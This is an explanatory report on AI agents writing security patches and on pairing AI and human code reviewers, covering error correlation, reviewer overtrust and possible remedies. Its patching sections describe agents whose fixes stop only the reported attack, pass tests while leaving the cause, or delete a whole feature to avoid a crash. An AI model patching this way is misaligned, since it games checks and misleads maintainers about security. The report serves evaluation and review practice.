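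Security researchers call a working attack of this kind a proof of concept. In September, *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well stopping a proof of concept shows that a patch has fixed the flaw. The researchers gave agents 213 vulnerabilities from 32 projects written in C or C++, each with an input that crashed the program and a report of the crash. They had moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the code and rewritten the surrounding lines, so that an agent could not simply recall the published fix.

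Shen and colleagues ran each patch against the original attack, then against variants they had generated by fuzzing (feeding a program many altered inputs). They also gave the patched program harmless inputs and compared its output with that of a version they had repaired by hand. Finally, they ran the project's own tests.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original attack | Stopped all variants tried | Also kept normal behaviour |
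|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

GPT-5 is almost level with the best models and far ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash when fixes are tested only against the original attack, but it comes last of the five under the full set of checks. Codex's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5% when the researchers raised the spending limit per task from $5 to $25. Systems built specially for repairing vulnerabilities did no better. One of them, Buttercup, solved 42.7% of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, while the two general-purpose agents solved nearly 60% with the same model.

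Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original attack but failed a later check, 41 only added a local guard near the crash. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a bug from an older benchmark in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. When a call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list. One condition contained 14 where it needed 13, so the compiler left the arguments unpacked in some of these calls. The part of mruby that runs the program then tried to read the missing list and read memory it should not have.

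The developers corrected the condition in the compiler, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash, inside a function for editing text. The agent's check stopped the reported crash, but the same mistake in a call that edits an array still caused a bad memory read. Worse, if the first argument was a list, the new check let it through and the program continued with the wrong data without warning.

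Some agents prevented the crash by removing the feature. In nDPI, a program for analysing network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracts details of encrypted connections. Less drastic changes were harder to notice. Eighteen Codex patches stopped every attack and passed the project's tests, and failed only the comparison of outputs. The researchers read all 18 and concluded that none had properly fixed the vulnerability.

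Shen and colleagues measured the 59% success rate only on C and C++ vulnerabilities, which they chose because the cause lay outside the functions named in the crash report. Such vulnerabilities are harder than average to fix, so the figure doesn't represent security patches in general. Newer models may do better, as GPT-6 Sol did at finding security bugs. But 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check still left part of the cause in place.

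### The argument over complex vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an even lower figure, which started a public dispute in August. The paper describes 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six recent vulnerabilities. Fixing each vulnerability required changes in several files, functions or code paths. Only 26% of the patches closed the vulnerability and left everything else working. Another 20% closed it but changed unrelated behaviour, and the remaining 54% left it open, added a new one, or both.

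The critics have good points. Wheeler (2026), in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, notes that news summaries often left out the word "complex". He also cites a review which found that some of the prompts contained instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test. The same review found that 86% of the patches it considered blocked the attack the agents had been given. But nearly every patch by the best agents in PatchBench also blocked one attack, so the 86% and the 26% can both be right.

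The grading is a more serious problem. AI models graded the patches, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile blog post, reports that their verdicts matched those of the human researchers only 65.9% of the time. It also reports that 248 patches for a Linux kernel flaw brought back a known bug, and that the graders caught only 24 of them. The missed patches made the agents look better than they were. However, the kernel maintainers' own first fix had the same bug. 1Password did not test human programmers on the six vulnerabilities, so nobody knows how many clean fixes they would have produced.

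The patches are better evidence than the percentages. For a vulnerability in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often neutralized certain characters in the user's text before passing it to a component that could run it as code. This may stop the reported attack, but a different input might still get through. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted one.

People write incomplete fixes too. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, reports that a growing share of security patches later turn out to be incomplete or possible to bypass. An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one because, once it is public, attackers can read the diff, see which part of the program was vulnerable, and try the code next to it.

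### Accepting a security patch

A team can guard against most of these failures with six steps. Here the shop follows them for the leaking search.

1. Reproduce the flaw. A developer or an agent turns the report into a test that types `' OR 1=1 --` into the search and receives other people's orders. The test should run in an isolated copy of the shop with invented customers, because a stranger's report can contain harmful code or instructions aimed at the agent.

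2. Name the cause. "The search pastes customers' text into the database command" is a cause, while "the search accepts `1=1`" only describes one attack. In 1Password's tests, 31% of the patches were clean when the agents had verified information about the vulnerability and its fix, but only 15% when that information was wrong. Someone who knows the code should therefore confirm the cause before an agent edits anything.

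3. Search for the same fault elsewhere. The page for returns may build its query in the same way. Models often repaired only some of the vulnerable paths, as Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet report in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the full paper on 1Password's tests. Any copy that remains can also spread. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), from November, found that agents write less secure code when the code around it is insecure. In at least 64.2% of cases they could identify the flaw and still reproduced it, and when asked why, they often cited the existing style. A general reminder about security helped but did not solve the problem.

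4. Confirm that the attack fails, and then try to get around the patch. The attack should work on the old code, fail on the new code, and work again when someone takes the patch out, which rules out a fault in the test set-up. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) applied this test to 23 patches by an AI system, and all 23 passed. PatchBench suggests that a pass at this stage is only a minimum. *P2Patch* (2026) recommends looking for a new attack on the patched code each time and using it to guide the next repair. An agent can propose the attacks, but only running them shows whether they work. The test itself may also be too strict. In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), a comparison of five models, five security tests rejected valid fixes, and correcting them raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. If the shop's test demands an error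 message, for example, it will reject the safe patch, which simply finds no product with such a strange name.

5. Test normal behaviour. Searches for "lamp" and "children's lamp" should both work, and customers should see only their own orders. A team has no hand-checked repair to compare with, as Shen and colleagues did, but it can run the old and new versions on the same ordinary inputs and ask for an explanation of every difference. This takes time when an attacker may already know about the flaw, but a hurried patch can cause an outage of its own.

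6. Scan the new code, including scripts, settings and tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorted the security flaws that agents had left behind passing tests. In 24.1% of the cases, the agent had introduced a vulnerability that was not in the original code, sometimes in a configuration file or build script. In another 5.9%, it had written a password or other secret into the code. Comparing the scan with one from before the patch leaves only the new alerts to read. Someone should also check by hand who can see or change what after the patch, because a scanner won't notice that `customer_id = ?` has gone missing.

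## Combining reviewers whose mistakes overlap

A team can add a second reviewer, either another agent or a person, to catch bugs its review agent misses. The second reviewer helps only by finding bugs the first one missed.

### What people and an agent catch together

CRBugBench, the benchmark of known bugs in past pull requests, includes 1,000 open-source bugs. Human reviewers caught 500 of them before the merge, and Claude Opus 5 found 321 (64.2%) of the 500 they missed. Together, the reviewers and the agent caught 821 bugs, which is the 82.1% that Yang and colleagues report.

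Opus 5 found 71.9% of all the bugs, and people found half. If Opus 5 had also found 71.9% of the bugs that people missed, the two together would have found 50% plus half of 71.9%, or 86%. The actual total was four points lower because bugs that are hard for people tend to be hard for the agent too. People likewise caught only 102 of the 281 bugs that Opus 5 missed, or 36%.

Human reviewers caught half of the bugs in the collection only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that reviewers had caught and missed, although their search had also found about as many of each. Nobody knows the true share, since the collection can't include bugs that no one has reported. If a project's reviewers catch only 30% of the bugs and the agent finds 64.2% of the rest, together they catch about 75%. This calculation also assumes that people read as carefully as they did before the agent arrived.

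Some of the differences between people and agents are systematic. People did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents did on severe bugs and faults that make a program unreliable.

### When a copy adds almost nothing

Suppose a review agent finds 70 of 100 bugs in the online shop's code. The table compares three possible second reviewers, using invented numbers.

| Second reviewer | Finds alone | Missed by both | Found by at least one |
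|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | 70 | 28 | 72 |
| Weaker model that misses different bugs | 60 | 15 | 85 |
| Equally good reviewer with unrelated mistakes | 70 | 9 | 91 |

The copy is as good as the first agent but finds only two bugs that the first agent missed, while the weaker model finds 15. Two runs of the same model differ a little because its output is partly random. But if the model has learned something wrong about how a library works, the error will probably affect both runs.

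Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. It works equally well for missed bugs. If the reviewers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the bugs, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one reviewer missing a bug doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same bugs. The correlation is about 0.9 for the two copies in the table and about 0.17 for people and Opus 5 in CRBugBench.

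Overlap between reviewers' mistakes can greatly increase the share of bugs that both miss. If one reviewer misses 10% of the bugs and the other misses 5%, only 0.5% get past both when their mistakes are independent. In the worst case, the first reviewer also misses every bug the second one misses, and 5% get past both.

Adding a reviewer also adds false alarms. A team could reduce them by acting only on findings that both reviewers report, but with the weaker model in the table, the team would catch only 45 bugs instead of 85.

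### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and code, so some of their mistakes are likely to overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this overlap on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. The overlap was larger between models from the same company. It was also larger between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so better models may not make more varied mistakes.

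Larger panels run into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine AI judges classify 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been unrelated, that should have happened less than once. A panel of *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r* is worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. The correlation here was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and even a hundred similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth about 2.6 votes.

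Neither panel reviewed code, but the benchmark of 265 security bugs shows a similar pattern. All eight models tested missed the same 23 bugs. Four of the models each found about three quarters of the bugs, so if their misses were unrelated, those four should have had only about one missed bug in common.

Choosing a second model from a different family, as is usually advised, may do little to stop both models from accepting the same false claim. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors were less correlated across families, with an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 within families. But both models accepted a false claim in 8.9% of cases across families, almost as often as the 9.8% within them. A second way of reading the verdicts reversed the order,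 with 8.9% across families and 8.4% within them.

The formula explains why the choice of family made so little difference. If two agents each miss 30% of the bugs, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 16.6% to 14.5%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using agents that each miss 25% reduces that share to 13%. These correlations come from a different task, so they are a rough guide to code review. Still, a team should not accept a clearly worse reviewer just because another company made it.

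### Choosing the second reviewer

The simplest option is to have the model that wrote the code review it in a fresh session, without the earlier conversation. In theory, this stops the model from defending its earlier reasoning. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Claude's average score, which combines recall and precision, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

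Adding a different model looked more useful. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one such review plus one by another company's model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between the models. A small outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than Claude did on its own work. On the code modules alone, Claude in a fresh session scored best.

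Song's data also has weaknesses. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them.

A team can also run several agents and have another merge their reviews. Yang and colleagues tried this with three reviews per pull request. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all three, the merged list's first five findings included the known bug in 61% of tasks. When Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one each, the figure was 60%. A single review by Sol reached 57% and cost less than a third as much.

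Surprisingly, mixing the models did not help. The merging agent kept only three or four findings per pull request on average, so it may have dropped bugs that only one model had reported. The calculation for two reviewers holds only if the team keeps every finding from both. A merging agent that treats agreement as a sign of quality would discard findings that only one model reported, which are the reason to use a second model.

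Teams can also divide a review among specialised agents, such as one for security and another for performance. Each may examine its own subject more closely, but if they all run on one model, they share its gaps in knowledge. In CRBugBench, giving parts of the review to helpers had mixed results.

A human reviewer takes more time than any agent, but their mistakes may overlap less with an agent's. The correlation of 0.17 between people and Opus 5 is lower than the correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found between models, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison. People also ask questions in reviews, which agents rarely do. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that more than 95% of agents' comments suggested improvements or reported defects, while 31% of people's comments on other people's code asked what a change was for or why the author had made it that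 way. Such a question can reveal that a change solves the wrong problem, which an agent that relies on the description will miss.

### AI reviewing AI

For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), Dorner, Bauer and colleagues asked 100 developers at five companies how they expected code review to change. One worried that when AI both writes and reviews code, "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model graded other models' answers. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

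A model can still find some of its own mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming contest problems, then review their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code, and it returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
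|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it fixed nearly two thirds of the wrong ones. The outside reviewer fixed no more of Claude's ten wrong programs than Claude did, and it broke many more of Claude's correct programs. No combination did better than Claude working alone, which cost about half as much as having Claude review GPT-5.5's drafts.

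Newer models have replaced both, so the ranking is out of date. The damage also depends on the reviewer being allowed to rewrite the program directly. If GPT-5.5 had only posted comments, its 13 harmful changes would have been false alarms, which someone could have checked by running the code.

In public projects, the AI that reviews an AI-written pull request usually comes from the same product that wrote it. In an August 2026 study of AI-to-AI reviews, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted 208,145 pull requests reviewed by the product that wrote them and 45,269 reviewed by a different product, with 4,773 in both groups. Copilot reviewed about 96% of the Copilot pull requests in the study, while a different product nearly always reviewed Claude Code's.

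The study found no obvious sign that products review their own pull requests more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those of other products. Devin and Amazon Q showed similar gaps, and Codex showed almost none. But a small number of pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference, and the pull requests in the two groups may differ in size and difficulty. More comments also don't necessarily mean more bugs found.

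Different products may run on the same model. Many let users choose among models from several companies, and public records rarely show which one a user chose. A team that buys a second tool for variety should therefore check which model it runs on. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no list of the real bugs, so they could not test whether the author and reviewer had missed the same ones.

### What field studies can and cannot show

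*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared outcomes for 3,109 pull requests by agents from the AIDev collection, which ends in August 2025. Its main comparison covers pull requests that reviewers commented on without formally approving them or requesting changes. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI tools and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people.

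A merge rate doesn't measure how many bugs a reviewer catches, because it can fall or stay the same when review improves. Suppose 20 of 100 pull requests contain a bug. With a reviewer who never objects, the project merges all 100. If another reviewer catches 15 of the bugs, the merge rate falls to 85% when the authors abandon those pull requests and stays at 100% when they fix the bugs.

The 23-point gap also doesn't show that AI review causes rejections. A maintainer who wants a change will usually comment on it, which moves it out of the AI-only group, so that group may consist largely of pull requests that nobody cared about. Consistent with this, 20% of the AI-only pull requests were still open, compared with 10% of those that only people had reviewed.

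Chowdhury and colleagues blame unhelpful comments. In 60% of the abandoned AI-only pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained words linked to serious problems. But they did not examine comments on the merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor. They also counted ordinary security scanners as AI reviewers, and GitHub's scanning bot had commented on 36 of the 98 abandoned pull requests.

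*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* tracked suggestions through 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects from 2022 to 2025. A suggestion counted as adopted if a later edit moved the code towards it and the project merged the result. Developers adopted 56.5% of the 25,673 suggestions from people and 16.6% of the 88,011 from agents. Of 383 sampled agent suggestions that developers discussed but did not adopt, 28.7% were wrong. In another 24%, the agent had found a real problem but the developer fixed it differently, so the adoption rate understates how many problems the agents found.

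People and agents also commented on different code, so the gap doesn't show what would happen if they traded places. The study has almost no data on agents reviewing other agents' work. Only 928 of the conversations began with an agent's comment on an agent's code, and in 872 of these the same agent wrote both the code and the comment.

The largest study, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It compared each project before it used AI reviewers, after its first simple AI reviewer, and after its first review agent. In projects that moved quickly to agents, the time to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand changed lines. It fell from 8.5 to 6 days where adoption was gradual, and did not change significantly where simple AI reviewers had already taken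 part in nearly every review.

Zhong and colleagues found no improvement in review quality, which they measured by looking for six warning signs in the review process, not by counting bugs. The signs included a missing description, a change of more than 500 lines, and one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. During the agent period, at least one sign appeared in 71% to 75% of the reviews by people alone and in 78% to 86% of those that involved agents.

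Most of that difference came from the sign about repeated reviewers. An agent that reviews every pull request triggers this sign however good its reviews are. The sign still indicates a real risk, because a reviewer that sees every change can miss the same kind of bug every time.

The agents may not be the only reason decisions got faster. Projects also changed their tools, staff and kinds of work over those four years, and teams chose which pull requests the agents reviewed. When an agent started a review, a person often added only one short comment. In one case, the person wrote that they could not reproduce the bug but that the change looked reasonable, and the project merged it. Adding that person to the review did little to improve the chance of catching a mistake.

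A team could measure the effect of a second reviewer by assigning one to randomly chosen pull requests and counting the bugs that turn up later with and without one. This takes months because most bugs take time to surface. A quicker test uses known bugs. Both reviewers examine the pull requests that introduced those bugs, without seeing each other's comments, and the team counts the bugs that only the second reviewer finds and the false alarms it adds.

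## Keeping human reviewers from trusting too much

A reviewer who trusts an agent too much stops looking for the bugs it missed and may also accept its incorrect comments.

### Two errors

Suppose the shop stores its prices in whole cents, so the agent's warning about totals of 49.9999999 is a false alarm. The agent also suggests rounding every total to the nearest dollar, which would give free shipping to an order of $49.60. A developer who accepts that suggestion has acted on wrong advice.

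The other error is missing a problem that the tool did not flag. For example, the agent overlooks the shop's outdated confirmation e-mail, and the developer approves the change without checking further. This error is harder to detect afterwards, because an approval looks the same whether or not anyone read the code.

The harm from relying too much on an agent depends on how good the agent is. In CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the open-source bugs and people found another 10.2%, for a combined 82.1%. If people relied on the agent so much that they found only half of those extra bugs, the total would fall to 77%. If they stopped reading altogether, it would fall to 71.9%, still more than the 50% that people caught by themselves.

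A team with a weaker agent can tolerate much less complacency from its reviewers. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 33% of the same bugs, and people caught another 28.5%. If complacency made reviewers miss more than about 40% of those additional bugs, the team would catch fewer bugs than it did without an agent. Both calculations assume that people act on every correct comment.

### How an AI review directs attention

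An early experiment used GPT-4, which is now long out of date. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic bugs, in 12 small programs. They collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The developers did a third of the reviews without help, a third starting from a review by GPT-4, and a third starting from a review that was presented as automatic but that the researchers had prepared to list every planted problem.

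Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's comments in their final reviews. Those who worked without help commented on widely varying parts of a program, while those who had an AI review mostly commented on the places it mentioned. With GPT-4's review, developers found more minor problems but no more serious ones. Even a perfect list of problems saved them no time, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

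Many of the points may have been right, so keeping 89% of them isn't in itself overtrust. The reviewers' narrower attention is more worrying, although it did not measurably reduce the number of serious problems they found. A current agent would flag many more of the serious bugs, which makes its list more useful but also gives reviewers more reason not to look beyond it. No published experiment seems to have repeated this comparison with a 2026 review agent, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

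In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (July 2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. Some of the revisions were wrong, and participants accepted these more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as coming from a human or an AI had no detectable effect. Suggestions that reviewers can accept with a click therefore need the most care in complex code.

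### Where the trust comes from

Explanations can make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people, including 16 professional developers, to judge nine small Python pull requests. GPT-4o recommended accepting or rejecting each one, with varying amounts of explanation.

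| What participants saw | Average trust, out of 5 | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Recommendation and review comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| The same, plus detailed explanations on highlighted lines | 3.99 | 77% |

Participants trusted the most detailed explanation most, but they most often followed the one with a middle level of detail. Gao and colleagues suggest that a detailed explanation gives readers more to object to. But the difference in agreement between those two versions was not statistically significant after correction, and a programming error had distributed the pull requests unevenly. Every recommendation matched the project's real decision, so the study can't show whether explanations help people notice bad advice. It does suggest that how much reviewers say they trust an agent is a poor measure of how often they follow it.

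Kamalı and colleagues argue that detailed, AI-written descriptions of pull requests invite the same uncritical acceptance. In their example, an agent links a small change to the wrong bug report, and the change's author approves the link. Other agents then summarise the change in light of that report and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. Kamalı and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

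Tidy code can have a similar effect. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a November survey of more than 100 people who use AI to write code, respondents who more often accepted code because it looked right also reported more subtle bugs, with a correlation of 0.66. Only 25% of respondents thoroughly read every line before running it. About half of the developers with at least eight years' experience did so, compared with roughly one in ten of the others. These are self-reports from people writing code, so they may not describe how the same people review a colleague's work.

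Passing tests can also make a harmful fix look safe. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others in July and August. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after the merge. Interviewees said that such changes may pass every test and that only someone who knows the wider system can see the damage.

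Users have little reason to keep checking an agent that is usually right. If ten of every 100 changes contain a bug, an agent that has Opus 5's recall and flags 5.9% of correct changes leaves nearly 90 changes without a comment, and fewer than three of those have a bug. A reviewer who catches 36% of the bugs the agent misses, as people did with Opus 5 in CRBugBench, would have to read all of those uncommented changes to find about one bug. Skimming feels reasonable to a reviewer who has found nothing for weeks, even though the agent is still missing more than a quarter of the bugs.

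Studies disagree about whether reviewers are becoming less careful. In the public projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people. But the paper also cites a study that followed individual reviewers and found that they approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if more pull requests get a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less closely.

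An author's seniority can also influence a review. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels. They rated identical code slightly higher when the label named a senior author. A note that the author had used AI made no detectable difference. The code contained planted bugs, but the study measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the engineers found.

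### Too much to read, and nobody responsible

Overloaded reviewers have to accept more code without checking it. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, developers reported how often they ran into various problems, and some also compared the present with the time before AI wrote code.

| Problem in review | At least half the time | More often than before AI | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
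| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

In a separate question, 46% said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers at the company had found strategies for the other main problems with AI review, such as imprecise or wordy comments, but offered none for overreliance.

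Having an agent review code first does not necessarily give people more time to read it carefully. In the same survey, 68% said AI had made their reviews faster, but developers who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than those who did not. This may be because overloaded people are more likely to turn to AI. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

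Responsibility becomes unclear when the author hasn't read the code either. One interviewee said some authors had told them that the AI wrote a line and they had "left it like that". Another said people send out what the agent produced and expect reviewers to catch any mistakes. Newman and colleagues chose most of their interviewees because they had heavy review loads. Responses to the wider survey were less negative on some points: respondents who said authors now ignored their comments less often outnumbered those who said authors ignored them more often.

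*3100 Opinions* reports that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% on a similar measure for people's pull requests. That developer may know the task best, but has also just steered the agent towards its answer. Counting this person as an independent reviewer reverses the comparison and makes review look more common for agents' work than for people's.

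### Distrust lets bugs through too

A correct finding does no good if a developer dismisses it. If an agent had 71.9% recall and developers wrongly dismissed a quarter of its correct findings, they would accept findings for only about 54% of the bugs. Developers reject many AI comments, including some correct ones. One developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) attributed this to the large number of false positives.

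Many reviewers say they are already more suspicious of code written by AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of all respondents, 64.9% said they started with less trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. If they couldn't check part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written pull request, while 19.4% would block a human one.

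Respondents also said they needed different evidence before approving AI-written changes. For these, 55.2% relied mainly on their own reasoning through the critical cases, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. Reliance on tests fell from 41.0% for human-written changes to 23.8% for AI-written ones. This shift is sensible because an agent can write a patch that passes the tests without fixing the bug. However, blocking a good fix leaves the old bug in the program.

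Respondents may be less cautious at work than these answers suggest. The survey placed the questions about human and AI-written changes side by side, which may have encouraged them to answer the two differently. In the experiments by Butler and colleagues and Singh and colleagues, labeling AI involvement had no detectable effect.

People may also fail to notice what influences them. In *An Eye for Trust* (2026), Yabesi, Amini and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 37 students as they judged six patches with randomly assigned labels. The students rated patches labelled "high priority" as better, but did not report that priority had influenced them. A team should therefore measure overtrust by what reviewers do, since their accounts of it are unreliable.

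### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested few of the usual remedies on code review, and the tests that exist are not very encouraging.

| Remedy | Evidence from code review |
|---|---|
| Form a view before reading the AI's | No direct test; borrowed from research on AI advice in other fields |
| Keep changes small | One small experiment: fewer false reports, no more bugs found |
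| Require evidence with each claim | No comparison with and without it |
| Label AI-written code | Experiments with mixed results |
| Name a responsible person | Reviewers ask for it; effect on bugs unknown |
| Limit review load | Developers report that it helps; effect on bugs unknown |
| Plant known bugs | Common in experiments, untested as a routine; borrowed from airport security |

Reviewers who read the diff before the agent's comments can choose where to look without being influenced by them. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues offers some indirect support for this order, since developers without an AI review looked at a wider range of places. But GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* recommends running the AI review first, so that the author can fix obvious problems before a human reviewer spends time on them.

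A team can get most of the benefit of both AI review and independent human review by having the agent go first and hiding its comments from the human reviewer. The author addresses the agent's comments, then the reviewer reads the revised diff and writes down any concerns before opening the agent's findings. A randomised trial at Meta in late 2024 showed that hiding AI output is practical. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviews took 5.5% longer when reviewers saw AI-written patches responding to their comments, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches for reviewers but left them visible to authors. This result doesn't show whether hiding the patches affected how many bugs reviewers caught.

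There is only modest evidence that smaller changes improve code review. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 28 developers and students reviewed changes to a small Java game. Half received everything in one pull request, and the others received two pull requests, each with a single purpose. The second group reported fewer problems that weren't real, but found no more bugs and understood the reasons for the change no better. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The paper also cites a separate study in which reviewers did significantly better on small changes.

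As a rule of thumb, GitHub suggests asking for a smaller pull request if the diff touches more than five unrelated files or if the reviewer can't state its purpose in one sentence. Splitting a change is worth trying because review agents also find fewer bugs in large diffs, and people accept more wrong suggestions in complex code.

Requiring evidence gives reviewers something to check, so they don't have to judge whether an explanation sounds right. For a bug fix, the evidence can be a test that fails on the old code. For a claim that a change is safe, it can be a list of the other places that use the edited function. GitHub also advises reviewers to follow the most important path through the change from input to output, including for empty and extreme values.

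Teams can also ask reviewers to explain their decisions. Gao and colleagues required every participant in their study to explain each decision in a text box after some people in the pilot finished suspiciously fast. They did not compare reviews with and without the box, so its effect is unknown. Some reviewers will just type "looks good", so a more specific question, such as which inputs they tried, would probably reveal more.

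Labelling AI-written code takes little effort, but a team shouldn't rely on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which people who knew that a language model had written the code searched and checked more, and had a higher mental workload. That study had only 28 participants, who were repairing short pieces of code, and the two larger experiments on reviewing found no detectable effect from a label. Labels may also have less effect once most code carries one.

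A named person can answer for a change when an agent can't. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a main reason to pause review of an AI-written pull request, twice the share who gave it for human-written ones. A companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls to reviewers when a pull request lacks reasons, checks or an owner. Its respondents wanted pull requests to have a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, checks beyond the automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged.

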